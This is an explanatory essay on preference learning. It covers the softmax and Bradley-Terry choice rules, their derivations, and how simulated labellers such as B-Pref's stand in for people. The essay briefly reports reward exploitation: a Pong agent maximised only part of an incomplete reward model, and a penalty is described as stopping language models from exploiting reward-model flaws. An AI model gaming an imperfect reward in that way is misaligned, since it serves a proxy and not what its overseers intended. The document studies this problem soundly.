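# Softmax models of human choice in preference learning, and how well simulated users stand in for people

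## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the program that answers in a person's place

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from the choices they make. Engineers use it to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a rule that measures it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, ordinarily needs such a rule, called a reward function, which gives better behaviours or answers higher numbers. Preference learning estimates the reward function from people's comparisons instead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method from simulated robots and video games to its most prominent use, training the language model behind ChatGPT.

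Collecting comparisons takes time because a person has to choose between two options, often thousands of times, and a researcher testing five methods may need thousands of choices for each. Many experiments therefore replace the person with a program. Usually the program has a reward function that the experimenters already know, and it converts rewards into choices with a formula, often the softmax choice rule. In newer work, a language model gives the answers. Researchers disagree about how well these programs can stand in for a person, and the points in dispute depend on where in the training process the program is used.

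### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version of this process that much later work builds on. One of its tasks was to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, which had no ready-made reward function. The robot first moves more or less at random. The system then shows a labeller two segments of its behaviour, each a clip of one to two seconds, and the labeller picks the better one. The labeller may also mark them as equally good, or as impossible to compare, in which case the system drops the pair.

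A neural network, the reward model, then learns from the recorded choices to score behaviour, so that the segments people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to get as much of this estimated reward as it can. As its behaviour changes, the labeller compares new segments and the reward model is updated. Learning the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

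The system has to keep collecting comparisons while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. To choose which comparisons to request, the system trains several reward models and sends the labeller the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

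*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version used for language models, in which a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A penalty keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, because it might otherwise exploit flaws in the estimated reward. Developers commonly collect all the comparisons before this training begins and do not return to the labellers during it.

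### From rewards to choices and back

A choice is not a number, so the method needs an assumption that connects the two. For options A and B with rewards R_A and R_B (for a segment, the sum of the rewards at each step), the usual one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. It is the two-option case of the softmax choice rule, under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. Someone who follows this rule is called "Boltzmann-rational" and is more likely, but never certain, to pick the better option. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players,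 where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

When β is 1, two segments with equal reward each have a 50% chance of being picked. If segment A's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 4, 98% of the time. Under this rule, the labeller makes fewer mistakes as the difference in reward grows.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices depend on reward. At 0 the labeller picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. Because β multiplies the reward gap, doubling β and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that β therefore cannot be inferred from choices alone and has to be calibrated with a known reward function. For the same reason, "β = 1" means little without the scale of the rewards. *Specifying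 Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) leaves β out of the formula and rescales the reward function until the average probability of a choice is 0.9. For a single pair, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2.

Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons of this kind can therefore determine only differences in reward. This is a limit on identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function.

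To fit the reward model, the learner looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ_A log P(A over B) + μ_B log P(B over A)]

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the labeller picked A, the reverse if the labeller picked B, and both are one half for a tie. Suppose the reward model scores A 4 points higher than B, with β still at 1. The loss is 0.02 if the labeller picks A and 4.02 if the labeller picks B, so one careless answer about an obvious pair can change the reward model a lot. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap in reward. This keeps each predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss on a single answer can't exceed about 3. They made this assumption because they thought people make mistakes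 at some constant rate, even on easy questions.

### Generating answers and interpreting them

An experimenter can use the formula to generate a simulated labeller's answers by computing the choice probabilities from a known reward function and sampling which segment the labeller picks. A learner uses the same formula to interpret answers, whoever gave them. These two uses are independent, and much confusion about simulated labellers comes from conflating them.

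In the simulated runs of Christiano and colleagues, the learner used the softmax formula only to interpret answers. An oracle produced the answers. This program always picks the segment with the higher true reward and reports a tie when the two are equal. The learner nevertheless assumed a softmax chooser that answers at random 10% of the time. Such a mismatch between the choice model a learner assumes and the way choices were really made is called misspecification. It was mild here because the oracle was more reliable than the learner assumed.

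Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, use the Bradley-Terry model only to generate artificial preferences. They state that their learning algorithm does not assume this model. The algorithm never sees the hidden reward function and does not assume that a true one exists or could be recovered. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe sampling the labels for their main experiments from the Bradley-Terry model, and their learner fits its reward model with that same model. This favours the learner, because its model of the labeller is correct by construction.

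The word "softmax" in a description of an experiment therefore does not show whether the choices in it contained softmax mistakes. The objection that people are not Boltzmann-rational also means different things depending on how the model is used. If the model generates the choices, the objection is that the data are unlike human data. If the learner uses the model to interpret choices, the objection is that the learner may misread real people, even when no simulated labeller is involved.

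### Kinds of simulated labeller

A large share of the experiments use one of three simple programs. The oracle always picks the better segment. A softmax labeller samples its answers from the formula with a fixed β. A random-error labeller takes the oracle's answer and flips it with a fixed probability. The table gives each program's chance of picking the better segment. It also includes the mixture that Christiano and colleagues built into their learner.

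| Reward gap | Oracle | Softmax, β = 1 | Oracle with 10% flips | Softmax, β = 1, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 62% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 93% |

The softmax labeller is the less reliable of the two on close pairs and the more reliable on clear pairs. Two simulated labellers could therefore make the same number of mistakes overall, but on quite different pairs.

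All three labellers appear in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built because, in their view, earlier experiments had relied on an unrealistically perfect teacher. Besides the oracle, a softmax labeller with β = 1 and a labeller with 10% flips, it includes one that declines to answer when neither segment earns enough reward and one that calls near-equal segments a tie. Another is short-sighted and discounts earlier moments by 10% per step, so a moment ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as the last. The learner is not told which labeller it faces and assumes Bradley-Terry every time. Lee and colleagues changed one trait at a time to isolate its effect, and they did not present any single labeller as a faithful model of a person. More recently, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*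 (2026) added noise to an oracle's labels by a scheme from B-Pref, altering 16% of them in one condition and 28% in another, to bring the oracle closer to real people.

Language models can also answer the questions, and then there may be no explicit reward function behind the answers at all. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, prompted commercial language models to say which of two responses was better. They varied the models and the prompts to imitate a pool of 13 different annotators, and flipped a quarter of the answers at random to imitate human inconsistency. (They call these models "oracle" models, in the sense of powerful ones. In what follows an oracle is always the program that never errs.)

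A simulated user writes a person's side of a whole conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. Before writing each new message, the simulated user privately assesses the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and those ratings can serve as the reward for training an assistant. The more common approach is to instruct an existing language model to act like a user. Neither kind of simulated user has a β that an experimenter can adjust. Their errors come from their training and instructions, and an experimenter has to find them by comparing the simulated users with people.

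### Why researchers simulate

Human answers for a single training run can be inexpensive. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per question, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not far above the roughly $25 spent on computing for the same run. Comparing methods over many runs requires far more answers. Zhou and Biyik's main comparison tests five methods, each in two variants, on 12 tasks with 12 random starts and 60 questions per run, for a total of 86,400 answers. At the contractors' pace, a person giving each answer afresh would need 72 to 120 hours without breaks, and any later change to a method would require more answers.

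Judging text costs more. Dubois and colleagues estimated that their simulated labels cost $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of what they paid people. Speed also matters when labels are collected during training, because the agent's next questions depend on the answers to its last ones. A program can answer immediately at any hour. Christiano and colleagues found that their contractors worked at uneven rates, and suspected that this and labeling mistakes partly explained why human labels sometimes worked less well than the oracle's.

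The known reward function is, to my reading of this literature's own arguments, the hardest benefit to replace.

Lee and colleagues score an agent by dividing the true reward it collects by the true reward collected by an agent trained directly on it. A score of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the true reward. This score can't be computed for real people's preferences, because nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, if there is one. The true reward in a simulation can also depend on things a person can't see in a video clip. The standard reward functions for simulated robots penalise large torques, for example, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty before comparing people with the oracle.

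### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether human error looks like softmax noise. Under softmax, the chance of an error depends only on the reward gap between the two options. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a teacher who errs more often when two clips look alike. Such clips can still differ a good deal in reward, as when a robot arm just reaches its target in one and just misses it in the other. A softmax labeller would rarely mislabel that pair.

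Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if a learner has the wrong model of its labeller. The learner may still rank behaviours correctly if the labeller's errors cancel out over many answers. But it may also treat a systematic error as a preference and train the agent to satisfy it.

Results obtained with a program may not carry over to people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one method averaged 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets, though on one walking task it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports a much starker case, in which 60% and 55% of the human labels on two datasets of a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward. A softmax labeller with any β above zero is more likely to choose the better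 segment than the worse one on every pair, so softmax noise would not be expected to make most labels wrong. Either the people were systematically wrong, or they were judging the hand by something that its reward function leaves out.

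## Where the softmax choice rule comes from and why it is the default

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the two-option form of the softmax choice rule in 1928 as a way of rating chess players, and psychologists, statisticians and economists have since reached the rule from quite different starting points. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen derivations. They concede that some of these nearly restate others, so the number of derivations alone is weak evidence for the rule. The derivations that matter most for preference learning start from a regularity in people's choices, from noise in what people perceive, or from a modeller's lack of information. Which one a researcher has in mind matters because only some of them are claims about people.

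### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from choice frequencies alone. His axiom concerns what happens when somebody picks from a shorter list. Suppose a labeller choosing among three clips picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If C drops out, then under the axiom the labeller still favours A over B by two to one, so A's share becomes 67% and B's 33%. In general, let P_T(i) be the probability of choosing option i from a full set T, and P_S(i) the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S. Then

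P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every option k in S)

To get from here to softmax, give each option a value v equal to its share of the choices from the full set. The axiom becomes

P_S(i) = v_i / (sum of v_k over every option k in S)

which is choice in proportion to a positive value. Because each v is positive, it has a logarithm, u, and substituting v = exp(u) gives exp(u_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials. Setting u_i = βR_i then produces the softmax choice rule.

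Luce's axiom doesn't require u_i = βR_i. Someone who chose in direct proportion to reward, with v = R, would also satisfy it. With rewards of 3 and 1, the proportional chooser picks the better option 75% of the time, and a softmax chooser with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time. The argument for the exponential is that rewards usually have no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every reward shouldn't change the choice probabilities. Adding 10 to both rewards lowers the proportional chooser's figure to 54% but leaves the softmax chooser's at 88%. Exponentials are the only smooth functions for which the ratio of two values depends only on the difference in reward.

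A learner who estimates rewards from choices can use the softmax formula without assuming anything more about the reward, since the estimated reward is whatever makes the formula fit. An experimenter who already has a reward function and samples choices from the formula also assumes that choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of that particular reward, on its particular scale.

Hamilton and colleagues recount that Luce imagined a person who narrows the options to a shortlist and then picks from it. He argued that the shortlist should not affect the final probabilities in a simple decision, but he expected complex decisions to depend on how people group the options along the way. The axiom is therefore a claim about behaviour that people can violate, most famously when two options are near-copies of each other. It does not explain why the same person would choose differently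 on different occasions.

### Noise in what the chooser perceives

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a reason in 1927. Each option makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option makes the strongest impression at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. The utility of option i is

U_i = R_i + ε_i / β

where ε_i is random noise, drawn independently for each option. The chooser always takes the option with the largest U, so every mistake comes from the noise.

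Thurstone assumed Gaussian noise. The softmax rule follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a standard Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). (Older papers call the same distribution "double exponential" or, confusingly, "Weibull".) Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley:

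1. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time E that follows the exponential distribution with an average of 1.
2. Multiplying every utility by β doesn't change which one is largest. It gives βR_i − ln E_i, which equals −ln(E_i / exp(βR_i)).
3. The option with the largest utility is therefore the one with the smallest E_i / exp(βR_i).
4. That quantity is also a waiting time, for an alarm that goes off at an average rate of exp(βR_i). The chance that option i's alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, and this is the softmax rule.

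The parameter β sets the size of the noise in each utility. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 it is somewhat larger than one unit of reward. The derivation doesn't require β to be the same for every question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows the noise to differ between prompts, which amounts to a separate β for each.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability for a pair is

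P(A over B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit rule. Its curve is very close to the logistic one. Luce himself printed a table showing nearly identical predictions for pairs, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. The same seems to hold for rankings: in simulations for *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025), results with Gaussian noise closely followed those with Gumbel noise.

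Researchers prefer Gumbel noise partly because it is convenient. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden noted that a flexible model with normal noise has no convenient formula for three or more options, and that with more than four the computation was impractical for standard statistical methods. Softmax has one simple formula for any number of options. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an analyst can estimate the weights by ordinary logistic regression, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains. But preference learning mostly uses pairs, for which the Gaussian formula is nearly as easy to compute, so habit probably explains much of the preference for softmax there.

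Yellott gives a principled reason to use Gumbel noise. If someone picks one drink from a tray with a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk, we can reasonably expect the chance of coffee to stay the same when the tray holds ten identical copies of each. Yellott proved that, among models with independent noise on every item, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of ten Gumbel draws also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, derives this property step by step. Having ten copies of each drink therefore raises the highest noisy value for all three drinks by the same amount.

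He also showed that pair comparisons can't establish that the noise is Gumbel. Other noise distributions give exactly the same choice probabilities for pairs, and their predictions differ from the Gumbel's only when people choose among three or more options. Pairwise data alone can at best confirm the logistic curve and can't identify the process that produces it.

It is also uncertain whether the noise comes from the person choosing. McFadden pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter picking someone at random from a population with fixed but differing tastes. In Access Magazine, he described his own models in the second way, as the product of a distribution of tastes. On that reading, nobody makes a mistake, and choices look random because the experimenter doesn't know who is answering. To tell the two apart, an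 experimenter has to ask the same person the same question more than once.

This matters when a learner pools answers from many annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate utility function and adds Gumbel noise, so the model includes both disagreement between annotators and inconsistency within each one. Suppose that A is better by 4 for three quarters of the annotators, and B is better by 4 for the rest. With β = 1, the pool picks A 74% of the time. A learner that treats the pool as a single softmax chooser will estimate that A is better by about 1, which is not true for any of the annotators.

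### Maximum entropy

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule without modelling how the person thinks. They suppose that a modeller knows only that the expected reward of the person's choices falls short of the best available reward by ε. Many sets of choice probabilities satisfy that condition. Following the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller takes the most spread-out set, so that the model contains no information beyond the condition.

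Write p_i for the probability of option i. The problem is to

maximise −Σ p_i ln p_i, subject to Σ p_i R_i = R_max − ε and Σ p_i = 1

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition, here β for the reward condition and λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives

−ln p_i − 1 + βR_i + λ = 0

so p_i equals exp(βR_i) times a factor that is the same for all options. Since the probabilities have to sum to 1, that factor is one over the sum of the exponentials, and the result is the softmax rule again. The size of the shortfall determines β. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the shortfall of someone choosing at random, β is 0, and a still larger shortfall makes β negative, for a person who tends to pick the worse options.

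To see what the principle adds, suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the shortfall is about 0.42. The softmax chooser, with β = 1, picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Someone who picks the best option 58% of the time and the middle one 42% does equally well on average, as does someone who picks the best 79% of the time and the worst 21%. The first person never picks the worst option and the second never picks the middle one, but a modeller who knows only the average has no grounds for assuming either habit.

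Jeon and colleagues present this as a model of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They call satisficing and Boltzmann rationality equivalent, but this is true only under their version of Simon's idea, in which the average reward has to reach a threshold. A literal satisficer accepts any single option above the threshold and rejects any below it. With a threshold of 1, such a person would never pick the worst option in the example, while the softmax chooser picks it 9% of the time.

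Pairs pose a further difficulty because, with only two options, the shortfall and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 already fix both probabilities, so maximizing entropy changes nothing. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the shortfall is 0.25, the person picks the better option 75% of the time under any theory. Maximizing entropy affects the probabilities for pairs only if the modeller applies the derivation to a whole series of questions at once, with one limit on the total shortfall. All the questions then share a single multiplier, so β is the same for a close pair and a clear one.

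Of the derivations here, maximum entropy most plainly describes a modeller's ignorance. It is a sensible basis for interpreting somebody's choices when little else is known about them. If the modeller learns more, for instance that people err mostly on clips that look alike, the same principle requires adding that as a condition, and the resulting rule is generally no longer softmax. Maximum entropy gives much less support to generating choices, because sampling from the rule treats the modeller's uncertainty as if it were the labeller's own randomness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model for a noise test, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Maximum entropy gives no reason to expect a person to make those particular errors.

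### A chooser who saves attention

The same mathematics can also describe the chooser's own problem. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out a model in which people maximise expected reward minus a cost for departing from a default set of probabilities. When the cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best probabilities are

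P(i) = d_i exp(βR_i) / Σ d_k exp(βR_k)

where d_i is the default probability of option i and 1/β is the price of departing from it. (Zeng and colleagues write β for the price itself.) If all the defaults are equal, this is the ordinary softmax rule. If a labeller's default is to click on the left-hand clip 70% of the time, two clips with equal reward get 70% and 30%.

In 2015, the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay gave a reason for such a cost with a theory of rational inattention. Finding out which option is better takes effort, so a sensible person looks only as closely as the stakes justify and then chooses on incomplete information. When the cost of looking is proportional to the uncertainty it removes, the choice probabilities take the form above, with the defaults equal to how often the person picks each option on average. Here softmax is a claim about people, and it assumes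 more than random utility does, because the noise results from a good decision about where to direct attention. It also means that β is not a fixed trait and should rise with anything that makes two clips easier to compare.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, add the drift-diffusion model to the theories that generate softmax probabilities. Psychologists use this model to explain how long decisions take. In it, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice.

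### One rule under several names

The rule has a different name in almost every field that uses it. The two-option version is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently of Zermelo, and some authors add Luce's name. Economists call the version for any number of options multinomial logit.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the chance of ranking all three options in order of reward is 67% for the first choice times 73% for the second, or 49%. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that this model follows from Luce's axiom together with a separate postulate about ranking. The postulate is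 needed because someone could obey the axiom in every single choice and still rank differently, for example by eliminating the worst option first.

Modern Elo ratings in chess usually use the same model on a different scale. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one unit of reward at β = 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

The term "Boltzmann-rational" comes from physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. In the choice rule, reward replaces negative energy and β replaces inverse temperature. The term is common in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir applied the rule to single actions in 2007. In their model, the probability that a demonstrator chooses an action grows exponentially with the action's long-run value, assuming the best possible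 behaviour afterwards. The learner uses the demonstrated actions to update a probability distribution over reward functions. A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to whole trajectories, or complete sequences of states and actions, and they too argued from maximum entropy.

Applying softmax to actions can predict different choices than applying it to trajectories. Suppose a path forks, with one route to the left and three to the right, and all four routes earn the same reward. A person who applies softmax to actions goes right half the time, because both turns have the same long-run value. A person who applies it to trajectories goes right 75% of the time, because three of the four trajectories go that way. A researcher who describes a simulated person as Boltzmann-rational therefore also has to specify what the person is choosing between.

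### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as one kind of choice

Jeon and colleagues made that question the centre of a general method. They treat nearly anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, and they need only two things to interpret it: the set, and a translation from each option into robot behaviour. Their formula is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour that c stands for)

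where c is the person's choice. They call behaviour that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
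| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the planned path |

One of their examples is a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A person compares a route over the rug with a route around it and picks the second. The robot learns to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. If the person demonstrates the route around the rug instead, the robot compares it with all the routes the person didn't take. Many of those never reach the goal, so the demonstration is also evidence that reaching the goal is good. The robot learns more from being pushed away from the rug than from the comparison, but less than from the demonstration. The push is evidence about the rug but not about the goal, because no possible push changes where the path ends.

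The softmax rule gives the probability of each kind of feedback under the same unknown reward function, so a learner can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This is a large part of the rule's appeal in robotics, because a learner that used unrelated methods for comparisons and demonstrations would have no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

The method depends on correctly identifying the options a person chose from. A comparison shows them on the screen, but in a demonstration the modeller has to assume what they were, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, a person who guides a heavy robot arm clumsily may have been unable to produce the smooth path that the model counts as a rejected option.

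Jeon and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback a learner should request, using eight simulated grid worlds and 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations were most useful at the start, and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. A program supplied answers without errors, and the learner used the softmax rule with β set to infinity, so each answer eliminated every reward function that disagreed with it. The result is about how much information each kind of feedback contains, and it is not evidence that human errors follow the softmax rule.

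### Odds multiply

Under the softmax rule, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β(R_A − R_B)). Multiplying them by the odds of B over C cancels R_B and gives the odds of A over C. If a person picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. The rule then predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%, which an experimenter can test.

Hamilton and colleagues show that the statistician I. J. Good worked in the opposite direction in 1955, starting from the multiplication of odds and deriving the Bradley-Terry model from it. The multiplication of odds is the right test for preference learning because it restricts choices between pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that Luce's axiom places no restriction on these choices, because the only smaller sets inside a pair are single options. The multiplication of odds still allows a person's choices to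 form a circle, as long as both directions around it are equally likely. In the example, the chance of picking A over B, B over C and then C over A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%, and the chance of the reverse circle is 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.25, also 5.6%.

This test distinguishes softmax from some alternatives better than from others. Yellott discusses Richard Dawkins's 1969 model, in which each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and the person's level of excitation varies at random. If the excitation exceeds only one threshold, the person picks that option. If it exceeds both, the person picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the person waits for another draw. The table shows each model's predictions for a chain of options in which the person picks each one over the next 75% of the time.

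| Steps apart in the chain | Softmax | Gaussian noise | Dawkins's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's own data very well. An experimenter would need about 2,800 answers on A against C to separate softmax from Gaussian noise at two steps by two standard errors, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. The models differ more on clear pairs, where the predicted error rate after four steps ranges from 0.3% to 3.1%, so a good fit to close comparisons is weak evidence about how often people get obvious ones wrong.

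Other departures from the softmax rule are easy to detect. For example, an oracle that prefers A to B and B to C, but reverses its answer 10% of the time, picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. From those two rates, the softmax rule predicts that the oracle will pick A over C 98.8% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time.

The test requires comparisons that form a loop. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that without one, any set of choice frequencies is compatible with the rule, because the analyst can always find values that fit. If people compare A, B and C only with a fourth option D, no pattern of answers can refute the rule. Data for language models can have the same gap. When labellers see only two responses to each prompt, the comparisons within a prompt can't form a loop, so the data can contradict the choice rule only when combined with the reward model's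 assumptions about how different prompts are related.

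## The case for testing on simulated labellers

Researchers often cannot check the softmax rule against human answers, because the comparisons never form the loops that could contradict it. Many still test their methods on softmax labellers. They defend this by treating a simulated labeller as a measuring instrument, whose faults are useful because the experimenter chose them and knows how large they are. This defence does not require people to follow the softmax rule.

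Lee and colleagues, who built the B-Pref benchmark, would ideally have used real answers, but they needed a known reward function to score the agents. Simulated labellers also let an experimenter repeat a run, or change one fault and nothing else. No one can ask a person to answer as before but with 10% more mistakes. Simulation also helps when a test needs many answers. B-Pref's robot-arm tasks allow 10,000 or 20,000 questions per run, so ten runs with each of its six labellers can take up to 1.2 million answers for one method on one task. Kaufmann and colleagues value the benchmark for being cheap and reproducible, and they think its deliberate faults bring it closer to real feedback than other simulations.

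### How B-Pref's labeller answers a question

One short program produces all six labellers. Given two segments, A and B, it works through four steps:

1. **Skip.** It adds up the true reward in each segment. If even the better total is below a threshold, δ_skip, it declines to answer.
2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, it calls the segments equally good.
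3. **Choose.** Otherwise it samples a choice from the softmax rule, giving later moments more weight if the labeller is short-sighted.
4. **Flip.** With probability ε, it reverses that choice.

The formula in the third step is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(D_A − D_B))), with D = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t, H is the number of steps in the segment, and γ is the discount. If γ is 1, D is the ordinary total. The labellers differ only in their settings:

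| Labeller | β | Discount γ | Flip probability ε | Threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | none |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | none |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | δ_skip |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | δ_equal |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | none |

The Myopic labeller gives later steps more weight. With a discount of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight and the first 25 carry less than 7%. The labeller always picks the segment with the higher discounted total, with no random errors, so it labels a misleading pair wrongly every time.

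Rewards have a different scale in every task, so Lee and colleagues set the thresholds to a tenth of the current agent's average reward per segment. If an agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is 3. The Equal labeller then reports a tie whenever the rewards of two segments are within 3 of each other. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the labeller requires a larger difference in reward before it prefers one segment.

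They did not rescale β in the same way. On Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. Two 50-step segments that differ by 0.02 per step differ by 1 in total reward, and the Stoc labeller gets that pair wrong 27% of the time. If they differ by 0.1 per step, the total difference is 5 and the error rate is 0.7%. Stoc is therefore close to an oracle on all but near-equal pairs, and its overall error rate depends on the task and on which pairs the learner asks about.

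### What the six labellers revealed

Lee and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two learning methods, and PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. PrefPPO is the original method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE, which three of B-Pref's four authors had developed earlier, first has the agent explore without reward, so that the labeller compares varied behaviour from the start. It also rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes.

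Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers, whose answers are never wrong, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Training the reward model on softened labels, so that each answer counts as 95% certain, barely helped with the Mistake labeller. That is disappointing because softened labels are the usual way to apply the older assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

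Less expectedly, on Quadruped, a harder task with a four-legged robot, PEBBLE and PrefPPO learned more from the Equal and Skip labellers than from the Oracle. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same pattern for PEBBLE, with average returns of 620 with the Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip, although each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely. A likely reason is that an oracle gives an equally firm answer whether two segments differ in reward by 0.01 or 10. The learner receives only the answer, so it pushes apart the scores of segments that are practically the same. A tie pulls the scores together, and a skipped question doesn't change them. If this is right, a perfect labeller is not necessarily the most useful one, and people who say "about the same" are giving the learner valuable information.

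The experimenters could also examine which pairs the learner selected for labelling. PEBBLE learned faster on Quadruped when it selected pairs on which its reward models were uncertain, even though the Equal labeller marked more of those pairs as ties. Selecting close pairs in this way probably also explains some of the trouble with Stoc, because a softmax labeller is least reliable on them.

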